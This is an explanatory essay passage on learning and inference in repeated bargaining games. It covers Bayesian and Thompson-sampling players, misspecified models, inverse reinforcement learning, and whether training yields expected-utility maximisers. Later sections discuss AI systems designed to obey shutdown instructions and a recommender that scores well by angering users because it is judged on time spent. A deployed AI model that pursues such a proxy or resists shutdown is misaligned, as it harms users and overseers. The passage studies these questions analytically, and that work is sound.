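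For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues replace the Bayesian player with one that uses *Thompson sampling*. This player draws one hypothesis at random according to its credences, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. With this method, the player above who always yielded would sooner or later draw the hypothesis with a credence of 0.1, insist, and find that the opponent gave way. Wyeth and colleagues prove that there are players of this kind that, in any computable game, follow a nearly best response with a probability that tends to 1.

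Such a player approaches objective rationality, even for moves that a Bayesian might never try. To do so, it must sometimes insist when its own beliefs give yielding the higher expected utility. In those rounds, it gives up subjective rationality to learn what a subjectively rational player would never have found out.

Even then, the players may reach a poor equilibrium. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that two Thompson samplers need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection by both is also a Nash equilibrium. He calls the solution purely theoretical, though he thinks computable approximations could lead to practical methods. A program can approximate the oracle's answers ever more closely, but it can never determine how close its current approximation is.

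All players must also consult the same oracle, which selects one set of mutual predictions for everybody when several would be consistent. This is a strong form of coordination, and anyone who doubts that players share a prior has similar reason to doubt that they share an oracle.

Meulemans and colleagues developed an alternative in which players predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such a player can treat its own choice as evidence about an opponent that resembles it. A player certain that its opponent is an exact copy expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so yielding is worth 2 and insisting is worth 0. The threshold of 1/2 no longer applies, because q now depends on the player's own action.

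If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these players converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each player follows the policy that is best given its beliefs, including those about how its actions correlate with other players' actions. Whether that policy is also objectively best depends on the dispute about Newcomb's problem. A critic can object that one copy's choice does not cause the other's, so a player whose copy yields would have got a payoff of 3 by insisting.

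### An opponent that copies

All of these results assume that the player's hypotheses include the opponent's true policy. If they do not, the player has a *misspecified model*, and experience may correct very little.

Suppose the player believes that the opponent yields with a fixed probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and assigns each possibility a prior of 1/2. The player yields when indifferent. In fact, the opponent yields in the first round and then copies the player's previous move.

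Both yield in the first round, for a payoff of 2. The next six rounds then repeat forever:

| Round | Credence in the 0.9 hypothesis | Predicted q | Player | Opponent | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | insists | yields | 3 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | insists | insists | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.82 | insists | insists | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yields | insists | 1 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.18 | yields | yields | 2 |
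| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yields | yields | 2 |

The player averages 8/6, or about 1.33, per round. It would average 2 by always yielding, which is the most any policy can average against this opponent. Yet every choice in the table is optimal under the player's own model, however much the player cares about the future. Under both hypotheses, the opponent's moves do not depend on the player's, so the player sees no reason to give up a gain now for better treatment later.

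The credences never settle because the opponent yields in exactly half of the rounds, a share equally far from 0.9 and 0.1. Under either hypothesis, the opponent's six moves have a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 1 in 1,370. A statistician who saw them repeated a few times would reject both hypotheses. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the credences don't reflect that both fit badly.

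If the player had also considered the hypothesis that the opponent copies, with a starting credence of only 0.001, the same seven rounds would have raised that credence to about 0.73. But the player would have had to think of copying beforehand. Albrecht and colleagues, who study algorithms that choose among hypothesised types, therefore add a separate statistical test of whether the hypotheses fit the observed moves at all.

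### Berk-Nash equilibrium

With a misspecified model, beliefs can also settle down and remain wrong. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where they settle. They measure how badly a hypothesis fits by its *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the truth. If the opponent really yields with probability q and the hypothesis says θ, the divergence is

D = q · ln(q/θ) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − θ)).

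This is the average amount per round by which the log probability of the observed action is lower under the hypothesis than under the true probabilities. It gives the earlier figure of 0.19 for a true probability of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.5.

Suppose the player again considers only 0.9 and 0.1, but the opponent yields with a fixed probability of 0.6. The divergence is about 0.31 for 0.9 and 0.75 for 0.1, so the player will become almost certain of 0.9, although it is false. In the original game the player then insists, which is objectively rational because 0.6 is above the threshold of 1/2. If each side instead loses 2 when talks fail, the threshold rises to 3/4. The player expects 2.5 from insisting and will keep doing so however much more experience it gets, but it receives an average of 1, when yielding would bring 1.6.

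In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, each player's policy is optimal given its belief, which assigns positive probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. When the players' models contain the truth, the result is a Nash equilibrium if what they observe fits only one distribution, and a self-confirming equilibrium if it fits several.

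The hypothesis that fits best can depend on how the player acts. One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a monopolist who does not know the demand for its product and assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. If the true relation is curved, the line that fits best depends on the prices the monopolist has charged, and the price it chooses depends on that line.

Their theorem doesn't cover the copying opponent because it leaves aside how a player's actions affect what others do later. But the same comparison explains why the player's beliefs keep changing. If the player settled on insisting, the opponent would always insist too, the hypothesis of 0.1 would fit best, and the player should yield. If the player settled on yielding, the opponent would always yield, the hypothesis of 0.9 would fit best, and the player should insist. The player could settle only by yielding at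 random in half of the rounds, with equal credence in the two hypotheses. It would then average 1.5 per round, still less than the 2 it would get by always yielding.

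## What is claimed when a policy is called utility-maximising

The player who faced the copying opponent had left copying off its list of hypotheses. It might instead try the more general hypothesis that the opponent maximises expected utility, and work out the utility function and beliefs from the opponent's moves. This hypothesis covers every possible opponent, including soft ones, hard ones, copiers and many others that the player would never have thought of, so by itself it predicts nothing.

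### Utility for doing what one does

Take any policy that never randomises, and write π(s) for the action it takes in situation *s*. Now define

U(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

Following the policy yields a utility of 1 in every situation, and no action can yield more, so the policy maximises expected utility. Beliefs make no difference because U depends only on the action, not its outcome. If the policy randomises, U can assign 1 to every action the policy sometimes takes. Randomising is then as good as any other choice, but U does not explain why the probabilities are, say, 0.7 and 0.3.

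The axioms of decision theory seem to rule out some behaviour. For example, a trader might pay a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another penny to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. The trader then has an apple again, is three pence poorer, and seems to have circular preferences, which would violate transitivity.

The preferences are no longer circular once an apple on the first day and an apple on the third count as different outcomes. The trader might value only a banana on the first day, only a carrot on the second and only an apple on the third, each at 2 pence. The three trades then bring 6 pence worth of fruit for 3 pence, a gain of 3 pence. Keeping the apple throughout would have gained 2 pence, so trading is better.

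The expected utility formula does not by itself rule out the circle. Ruling it out requires a further claim about what traders want, namely that the calendar date is no reason to want a fruit. That claim is probably true of most traders, though many people would pay for coffee in the morning and pay to avoid it at midnight.

### Three models of the copying opponent

Against a player who always yields, the copying opponent always yields too. Here are three ways to describe it as an expected utility maximiser:

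| Utility | Belief about the player | Predicted move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for copying, 0 otherwise | Any | Yields |
| The payoffs of the game | The player will yield whatever happens | Insists |
| The payoffs of the game | If the opponent insists once, the player will insist for ever | Yields, if it cares enough about the future |

The model that assigns utility to copying fits perfectly, but only because the observer wrote the policy into the utility function. The model that uses the game's payoffs and a correct belief about the player is wrong in every round, since insisting would bring 3 and yielding only 2.

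The last model keeps the payoffs and changes the belief. Let δ be the opponent's *discount factor*, the value it puts on a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. Yielding for ever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). Insisting once would bring 3, after which the opponent expects the player to insist for ever, and it could then do no better than yield for 1 per round. That is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Yielding is at least as good when

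2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

The belief is false, because this player would have gone on yielding. But the opponent never insists, so it never finds out.

The observer can extend this model to the whole copying policy, this time by writing the policy into the opponent's beliefs. In the extended model, the opponent believes that the player will yield from now on as long as the opponent copies, and will insist for ever once it fails to copy. If the player has just insisted, copying means insisting, which brings 3 now instead of 2 and also avoids the punishment. With δ of at least 1/2, copying is then the best choice in every situation the opponent actually reaches. Each time the player insists, this belief turns out to be wrong, and the opponent must treat the move as a slip.

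An opponent's behaviour alone doesn't determine its utilities or its beliefs, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. An observer can learn about one by assuming the other. Suppose the opponent yields. If its utilities are the payoffs in the table, it must fear retaliation. If it expects no retaliation, it must like mutual yielding at least as much as winning outright.

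### Preferences or irrationality?

The observer also has to decide how competently the opponent pursues what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person's policy into a *reward function*, which gives the utility of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, at least one planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

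They describe three such degenerate explanations, which work for any policy that does not randomise:

- The person cares about nothing, and the planner produces the policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what the policy does, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

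On the last of these, the copying opponent hates copying and is perfectly incompetent at avoiding it.

The natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and argue that this does not help:

1. Running a planner on a reward function is a short step that produces the policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the shortest description of the policy itself.
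2. A few extra lines turn a description of the policy into any of the degenerate explanations.
3. The degenerate explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

We cannot even tell whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives the same policy, and a very short program can do this.

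The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture, with informal support, that the sensible explanation of a human is more complex than the degenerate ones. The sensible explanation would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for simple opponents. If a programmer wrote an opponent to maximise the payoffs in the table, the sensible explanation may be as short as any other. Even then, the reversed explanation is just as short, so the observer still has to assume something about what opponents want or how well they plan.

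### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The agent's planner is unknown, so the algorithms assume one. Some assume that the agent always chooses optimally. Others assume that it is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that it takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the total reward the action leads to if the agent acts optimally afterwards. β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action.

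Economists have long estimated preferences in much the same way so that they can predict behaviour under conditions nobody has tried, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so past sales reveal little about what a low tax would do. One group of economists estimated what car owners want and used the estimates to simulate other tax rates. But several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust count among the basic difficulties of both fields.

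Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If an opponent insists with probability 0.7 in a one-off game, the Boltzmann model implies that β times the utility difference between its actions is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The utility difference could be 0.85 with β = 1 or 0.42 with β = 2, but it doesn't matter which, because the unit of utility is arbitrary.

A less obvious ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the discount factor and how actions lead from one situation to the next. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour then determines the reward function only up to a *potential*, a number Φ(s) for each situation. To add a potential, the observer changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* as follows:

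r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a bonus on entering a situation and loses it on leaving. Over a whole course of play, the bonuses and deductions cancel except for the deduction for the starting situation, which no action can change. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same.

The cancellation depends on δ. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for the standard models of behaviour the ambiguity does no harm as long as one uses the reward function in the environment it came from. If the discount factor or the effects of actions change, even slightly, they prove that a good result is no longer guaranteed. Some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are then as wrong about the new environment as the paper's measure allows. This is a worst case, and extra knowledge about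 the reward could exclude it. But an economist simulating a new tax, or a player predicting how an opponent will act in a new game, needs a reward function that still works when the environment changes, and behaviour alone does not guarantee one.

### What an opponent does not reveal

In a game, the player's own policy limits what it can learn. Suppose the player faces either an ordinary opponent, which gets 0 if both sides insist, or a tough one, which gets 2. Both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and know the player's policy. If the player always yields, either opponent expects 3 from insisting and 2 from yielding, so it insists about 73% of the time. Because both opponents behave the same way, the player can't learn which one it faces, however many rounds it watches.

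Yet the difference matters, because if the player always insisted, the ordinary opponent would yield 73% of the time and the tough one only 27%. The player would average about 2.2 against the ordinary opponent and 0.8 against the tough one, compared with about 1.27 against either if it always yielded.

This player could find out by insisting now and then. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games a player who keeps to one fixed policy, even one that mixes actions, cannot push its likely loss from acting on the inferred reward below a certain level, however many rounds it watches. Their algorithm instead changes the player's policy, choosing policies to which the opponent's responses will be informative. The loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. This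 guarantee depends on their assumption that the opponent is Boltzmann-rational and responds to whatever policy the player adopts.

### When the model of rationality is wrong

Skalse and Abate also ask how far the assumed planner may differ from the real one before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. An algorithm that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error in that assumption. The Boltzmann model tolerates more error if the observer only wants to know which policies are optimal for the agent, because the agent then only has to take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the observer wants to rank all policies by how good they are for the agent, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β.

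The standard models also fail when the discount factor is wrong, and the copying opponent helps show why. Suppose the observer correctly believes that the opponent fears permanent retaliation, but does not know the value *x* it places on winning outright. Yielding is optimal when 2 ≥ x(1 − δ) + δ, or x ≤ (2 − δ)/(1 − δ). An observer who takes δ to be 0.3 concludes that *x* is at most 2.43, while one who takes it to be 0.8 concludes only that *x* is at most 6. If *x* is actually 3, the first observer has ruled out the true value, underestimating how much the opponent values winning because they overestimated its impatience.

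*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that if a model omits part of the situation, the learned reward can also reflect the agent's beliefs and constraints. For example, an algorithm whose model omits retaliation would represent the copying opponent's supposed fear of it as a liking for mutual yielding.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the assumed decision model is wrong, the reward it implies is still well defined but might not be the agent's own. So an algorithm can return a definite utility function without any sign that the model is wrong, and its output is no evidence that the opponent has such a function.

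### What gives the claim content

The simplest way to make the claim informative is to limit the utility function before looking at the behaviour. If the opponent's utility is its payoff in the table, the claim rules out, even in a single round, any action that no belief could make best. If the observer also fixes the belief, for instance by requiring it to match the record of earlier rounds, only one action remains except in a tie. This version of the claim is false for the copying opponent, although different behaviour would have made it true.

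The limits may come from knowledge of who built the opponent and for what purpose, or of what similar opponents have wanted. The claim that the opponent maximises expected utility then gets much of its content from this knowledge, and is only as reliable as the knowledge is.

A utility function can also be informative because it is short. The reward in chess fits on one line (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). With a few more lines for the rule "choose the move that leads to the best result against perfect play", this describes a perfect player, whereas a list of that player's moves in every position would be too long to store. The artificial utility that assigns 1 to each action of the policy is no shorter than such a list, because it contains the whole list.

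A description in terms of utility has to be compared with such a list or with descriptions that do not mention utility. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a planner and reward together cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy, because they also describe the policy. For the copying opponent, "repeat the player's last move" takes one line. The model with payoffs, a discount factor and a belief about retaliation takes several, so here the utility function makes the description longer.

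Predicting behaviour in new situations is a stricter test. Suppose the copying opponent is told that round 10 will be the last. If it had been yielding for fear of retaliation, it should now insist, because the player has no later round in which to retaliate. If it still yields, as the utility for copying predicts, the observer can reject the retaliation model, but only if the observer had already fixed the beliefs it attributes to the opponent. Otherwise the observer can always keep the model by claiming that the opponent did not believe the announcement.

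A system that truly maximises utility may still be hard to predict, even if the observer knows its utility function. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the observer knows this function, that the system maximises it, and that the system's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B, and patients then start to take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The system may believe that A will now work for 80% of them and B for 20%, or that A will work for 40% and B for 80%. Both beliefs are consistent with everything the observer has seen, but the first leads the system to choose A and the second leads it to choose B.

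Bellot and colleagues derive exact criteria for when an observer can still rule out a choice. Broadly, this is easier if the new condition was already common in the old environment. If the system learns that something will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice from its past behaviour. The same is true if the system actually pursues a substitute for the known utility and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. So one failed prediction does not prove that an opponent isn't a maximiser, since the observer may have been wrong about its beliefs. But if the observer excuses every failure this way, the claim that the opponent is a maximiser is again compatible with any behaviour.

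### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the *intentional stance*, which constrains which beliefs and desires can be attributed to something. Taking this stance means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The thing need only act as if it had those beliefs and desires. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes.

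This answers the triviality objection in principle, because an observer is not free to invent whatever belief fits the behaviour. But the copying opponent is a hard case. After twenty rounds against a player who has always yielded, it ought to expect more yielding and to want the larger payoff. The stance therefore predicts that it will insist, and the prediction fails every time.

Someone who favours the stance can attribute a different desire to the opponent, such as a wish to treat others as they have treated it. This motive is familiar, not ad hoc, and it predicts every move in ordinary play, including the last round. But it can predict the wrong move when the rules restrict what the opponent can do. For example, the player might insist in round 5 and then choose to yield in round 6, when the rules force the opponent to yield too. An opponent that wanted to get even would insist in round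 7, but the copying opponent yields because it responds only to round 6.

"It repeats the last move" is therefore both shorter and more accurate than the story about getting even. Dennett could accept this, because his view doesn't require an observer to talk of desires when a simple rule works better. He called predicting what a thing will do from how it is designed to work the *design stance*.

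A player who has not discovered the rule may still do well with the story. It will conclude that insisting provokes insistence and that yielding works better in the long run. It will then yield in every round, which is the best it can do against this opponent.

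## Does training make a system maximise expected utility?

An observer who assumes that an opponent maximises expected utility can predict little without also knowing something about what the opponent wants or believes. Knowing how the opponent came about might help. If it is a learned system, training rewarded some of its behaviour and discouraged the rest, and its developers discarded versions that did badly. Some writers on AI safety have argued that such a process must produce something close to an expected utility maximiser, because any other kind of system could be tricked out of its resources.

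### The argument from exploitation

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro put forward this argument in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* describes a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, the traveller pays $50 for a taxi to each preferred city in turn and ends up back in Berkeley, $150 poorer.

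Yudkowsky expects strong optimisation of almost any kind to remove such behaviour. The system or its programmers may notice the loss and change the behaviour, or a training algorithm that rewards having money left may make circular trips rarer. The $150 loss is enough reason for the change, so none of this requires knowledge of decision theory.

*[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?* announces a philosophical paper of 2023 that spells the argument out and concludes that it fails. The argument runs roughly as follows:

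1. If a system violates the axioms of expected utility theory, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Highly capable systems will avoid such losses.
3. Highly capable systems will therefore satisfy the axioms, and so act as if they maximised expected utility.

The conclusion is only about how the system acts, so it does not matter whether the system calculates anything. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so an observer would still need to find out which one the system has.

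### The four axioms

The best-known axioms are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They concern preferences between lotteries, which yield outcomes with given probabilities.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
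- *Independence*: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, if the other 90% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
- *Continuity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is small enough, but not if it is large enough.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they can be represented as maximising expected utility.

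The taxi rides illustrate a violation of transitivity. To illustrate a violation of independence, Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that $1 million has more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies that it has less.

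The second choice is a one-in-ten chance of facing the first. Someone with both preferences might therefore pay a penny to swap the 10% chance of $1 million for the 9% chance of $5 million. If the one-in-ten chance then comes up, they face the first choice again and pay another penny to swap back. They end up with the $1 million they would have had without swapping, minus two pennies.

People who looked ahead would foresee the money pump and refuse to pay the first penny. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore considers agents who know beforehand which choices are coming and still pay for something they could have kept for free. He aims to show that certain preferences are irrational, not to predict that AI systems won't have them.

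### Refusing every risk

Suppose a system cares most about obeying an instruction to stop. It also prefers to finish its task, but it will not accept any chance of disobeying, however small, to finish it. This violates continuity. The system would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of disobeying, and would also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance.

Paying a penny each time for ever smaller benefits isn't a sure loss, even if it looks odd, because the system gets something it values each time. No known argument shows that violating continuity leads to a sure loss. An adversary could promise to remove the last trace of risk for £100, but the system would have to consider whether the adversary was lying and whether spending the £100 elsewhere could reduce the risk more.

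Some researchers want to build systems of this kind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes *lexicographic utilities*, under which other goals matter only between options that do equally well on shutdown, just as the second letter matters in alphabetical order only when the first letters are the same.

A system that ranks avoiding disobedience above all its other goals might not be very useful. Almost anything it does will slightly change the chance of disobedience, so if it took the ranking literally, it would hardly ever pursue those other goals. Training for good performance would discourage this, and a practical system would probably ignore very small chances. It would do so to avoid wasting effort, even if nobody had exploited it.

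### Preferences with gaps

An agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always chooses something when it has to, as Thornley (2023) explains in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. Suppose someone has no preference between receiving a Fabergé egg and recovering a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a *preferential gap*. The unanimity rule for sets of priors also produces such gaps. When q could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, neither insisting nor yielding was better under every prior, and an extra payoff of 0.1 for insisting would not have changed that.

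A gap in a system's preferences can lead to a loss. Suppose a purchasing system prefers one contract to another only if the first is better on price or delivery time and worse on neither.

| Contract | Price | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 10 days |
| **B** | 120 | 5 days |
| **C** | 101 | 10 days |

The system holds contract A. It has no preference between A and B, so it may swap A for B. It has no preference between B and C either, so it may then swap B for C. After both swaps, it pays 1 more than it did under A for the same delivery time.

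Under Thornley's remedy, the system never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses C and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred C to B.

Thornley argues that the rule never forces agents to act against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive and they foresee both the offers and their own later choices. Suppose an agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Y and Z would both be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down X.

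A cruder rule is to swap only for something strictly better. The system would then refuse B and never end up with C. But if the next offer would have been to exchange B for a contract at a price of 99 with delivery in 10 days, the system would miss a contract that is better than A. To avoid both kinds of loss, it has to compare whole series of swaps.

One reply to Thornley is that a system with such a rule looks like a maximiser. After swapping A for B and refusing C, it acts as if B were worth at least as much as A, and A more than C. However, a system with the same rule that started with B and had never held A might accept C. Its choice between B and C depends on earlier offers, so no fixed utilities for the three contracts fit both cases, and an observer can't assign any before the system starts choosing.

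A critic in the comments on Thornley's article objects to its title and proves a small theorem. If an agent puts a price on every possible exchange, and no series of exchanges can take its money and return it to where it started, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley replies that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The theorem also assumes that preferences have no gaps, since the agent has a price for every exchange. The *complete class theorem*, which people often cite in this context, likewise assumes complete and transitive preferences.

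By the end of the exchange, the two agree on what the theorems prove. The critic thinks the more important omission is that none of the theorems shows that an AI system will have goals at all. Showing this needs a separate argument, though the critic believes plausible ones exist.

Developers might also leave gaps in a system's preferences on purpose, since *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* recommends them for systems that people can shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the technical solutions to this problem greatly reduce performance. If that is right, competition between developers will discourage such designs even if nobody can exploit them.

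### Do capable systems avoid exploitation?

Even if every violation of the axioms made a sure loss possible, a capable system might not remove them all, because a violation causes no loss until someone exploits it. That person must know the system's preferences, want to profit from them and be able to make the offers. For example, if a system has circular preferences among three rare minerals, only someone who has those minerals to trade can exploit them.

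Satisfying the axioms also gives limited protection against swindlers, who usually succeed by lying, making threats or knowing more than their victims. In the insist-or-yield game, a player who falsely convinces an ordinary opponent that it will insist gets 3, even if the opponent's preferences are consistent.

Consistency can also take a lot of computation. If 20 yes-or-no facts bear on a decision, the expected utility of a single action is a sum of about a million terms, and each further fact doubles the number. A system can shorten the sum by ignoring some facts, but it may then miss something important. A system that only acts as if it had done the calculation faces the same difficulty, because its habits would have to lead to the same choices as the full calculation.

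Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency takes too much effort. In his example, a system gives a mathematical claim a low probability. When asked for the probability that both the claim and a certain lemma are true, it notices that the lemma would help to prove the claim, and gives a higher probability. These answers are inconsistent, because two statements can't be more probable together than one of them is alone. The effort needed to remove every such inconsistency might be more useful elsewhere, for example in teaching the system about financial markets so that better-informed traders can't take its money.

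Company boards face strong competitive pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob in the order X, Y, Z, and Carol in the order Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Someone who controlled the agenda could lead the board through a series of votes back to the plan it started with. Boards presumably keep voting because this seldom happens or because voting has other advantages. An AI system in which three models voted on every decision could have circular preferences for the same reason.

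Greater intelligence might make consistency harder. People violate the axioms in many ways, while the choices of many animals roughly satisfy them, possibly because people draw finer distinctions and so have more preferences that can conflict. The evidence for language models is mixed. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites findings that larger models have more consistent preferences, but also that capable models are still substantially inconsistent.

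It is more plausible that training and competition only push systems towards consistency, most strongly where inconsistency is common, harmful and easy to correct. A trading program that faces thousands of rivals every day will probably stop paying for series of trades that leave it with what it started with. It may still have circular preferences among things that nobody has ever offered it. So if an opponent has had long practice against people who tried to exploit it, a player has some reason to model it as a maximiser in similar negotiations, and less reason in unfamiliar ones.

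### Systems that an observer cannot exploit

Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimised systems will look consistent "from our perspective". If people can predict a large inconsistency in advance, then finding it can't take much computing power, so the system could find and remove it too. People should therefore reason about such a system as if it were consistent, even though it isn't. He allows that some inconsistencies may be too harmless to be worth fixing, and that a system might become powerful just by running a fixed algorithm on a great deal of hardware, without much optimisation of its behaviour.

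A comment on *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?* similarly argues that it is useful for a particular observer to model a system as maximising utility if that observer cannot exploit it. But the commenter admits that this argument is a little circular, because exploitation is defined relative to some scoring function.

For example, the taxi rides are a loss only if the traveller would rather have $150 than three rides. Similarly, by the payoffs in the table, the copying opponent from the previous section gives up 1 every round against a player who always yields, but it gives up nothing if it values copying for its own sake. An observer has to know what a system values before looking for ways to exploit it, so the observer cannot learn those values by failing to find any.

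Even when the payoffs are known, an opponent that nobody can exploit need not be a maximiser. Suppose each side picks heads or tails, and one side wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent that picks by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average against everyone. If the player always made the same pick, a maximiser that noticed would win every round, but the coin-tosser would still only break even on average. A player who modelled the coin-tosser as a maximiser would therefore wrongly expect to lose by repeating a pick.

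The commenter thinks part of the defence still holds, because a weak chess player may have no better model of a stronger player than that they will make good moves. This seems right, but the rules of chess already define what counts as good, and the weaker player has evidence of the other's skill. The model is also better at predicting results than moves, so the weaker player can be confident of losing without being able to predict the next move. Knowing that the opponent will probably do well does not help much in the insist-or-yield game, since the opponent could do well by insisting or by yielding.

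### What training rewards

A more direct argument is that a system trained to get high rewards must end up pursuing reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls the belief that a trained model satisfies its objective the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, and argues that it is almost surely false in practice.

In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. The training algorithm then makes actions that led to high rewards more likely in similar situations. The algorithm needs the reward to make these adjustments, but the trained system may not represent reward at all, and it can keep working after the rewards stop.

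Maier and colleagues divide a model's shortfall into three parts. Let L be a policy's average error over all the situations it will meet after training. Then

L(trained model) − L(best possible policy) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

- *Optimisation error* arises because the algorithm stops before it has found the best settings for the training data.
- *Estimation error* arises because the training data are a limited and often biased sample of the situations the model will meet.
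- *Approximation error* arises because a model of limited size may be unable to represent the best policy, whatever its settings.

No part can be negative, so the model satisfies its objective only if all three are zero. A model that narrowly misses this strict standard may still act much like a maximiser in the situations it trained on. Estimation error is the most serious of the three for predicting the model's behaviour elsewhere, because a limited sample does not determine what it will do in situations unlike those in the sample.

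Suppose a system learns the insist-or-yield game against opponents that yield with probability 0.3, and later meets opponents that yield with probability 0.8. Its average payoffs would be:

| Policy | In training (q = 0.3) | Afterwards (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Finds out q and gives the best response | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Always insists | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Training discourages the system from insisting all the time, but it doesn't favour the policy that responds to q over the one that always yields, because both earn 1.3. If working out q takes any effort, always yielding may even have an advantage. A system that always yields might have no goal, or its main goal might be to prevent talks from failing, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way.

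Maier and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage and failed when insects appeared against other backgrounds. Similarly, a negotiating system might learn to insist whenever the other side sounds hesitant, if hesitant opponents usually yielded in training. It would then also insist against opponents that only pretend to hesitate.

A deployed system can also change the situations it faces. If other negotiators learn that it always yields, they will start to insist every time, and its average payoff will fall from 1.3 to 1. The objective also may not match what the developers wanted. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a recommender system that is meant to benefit its users but is judged by the time they spend on the platform. Content that makes them angry or anxious can score well by that measure.

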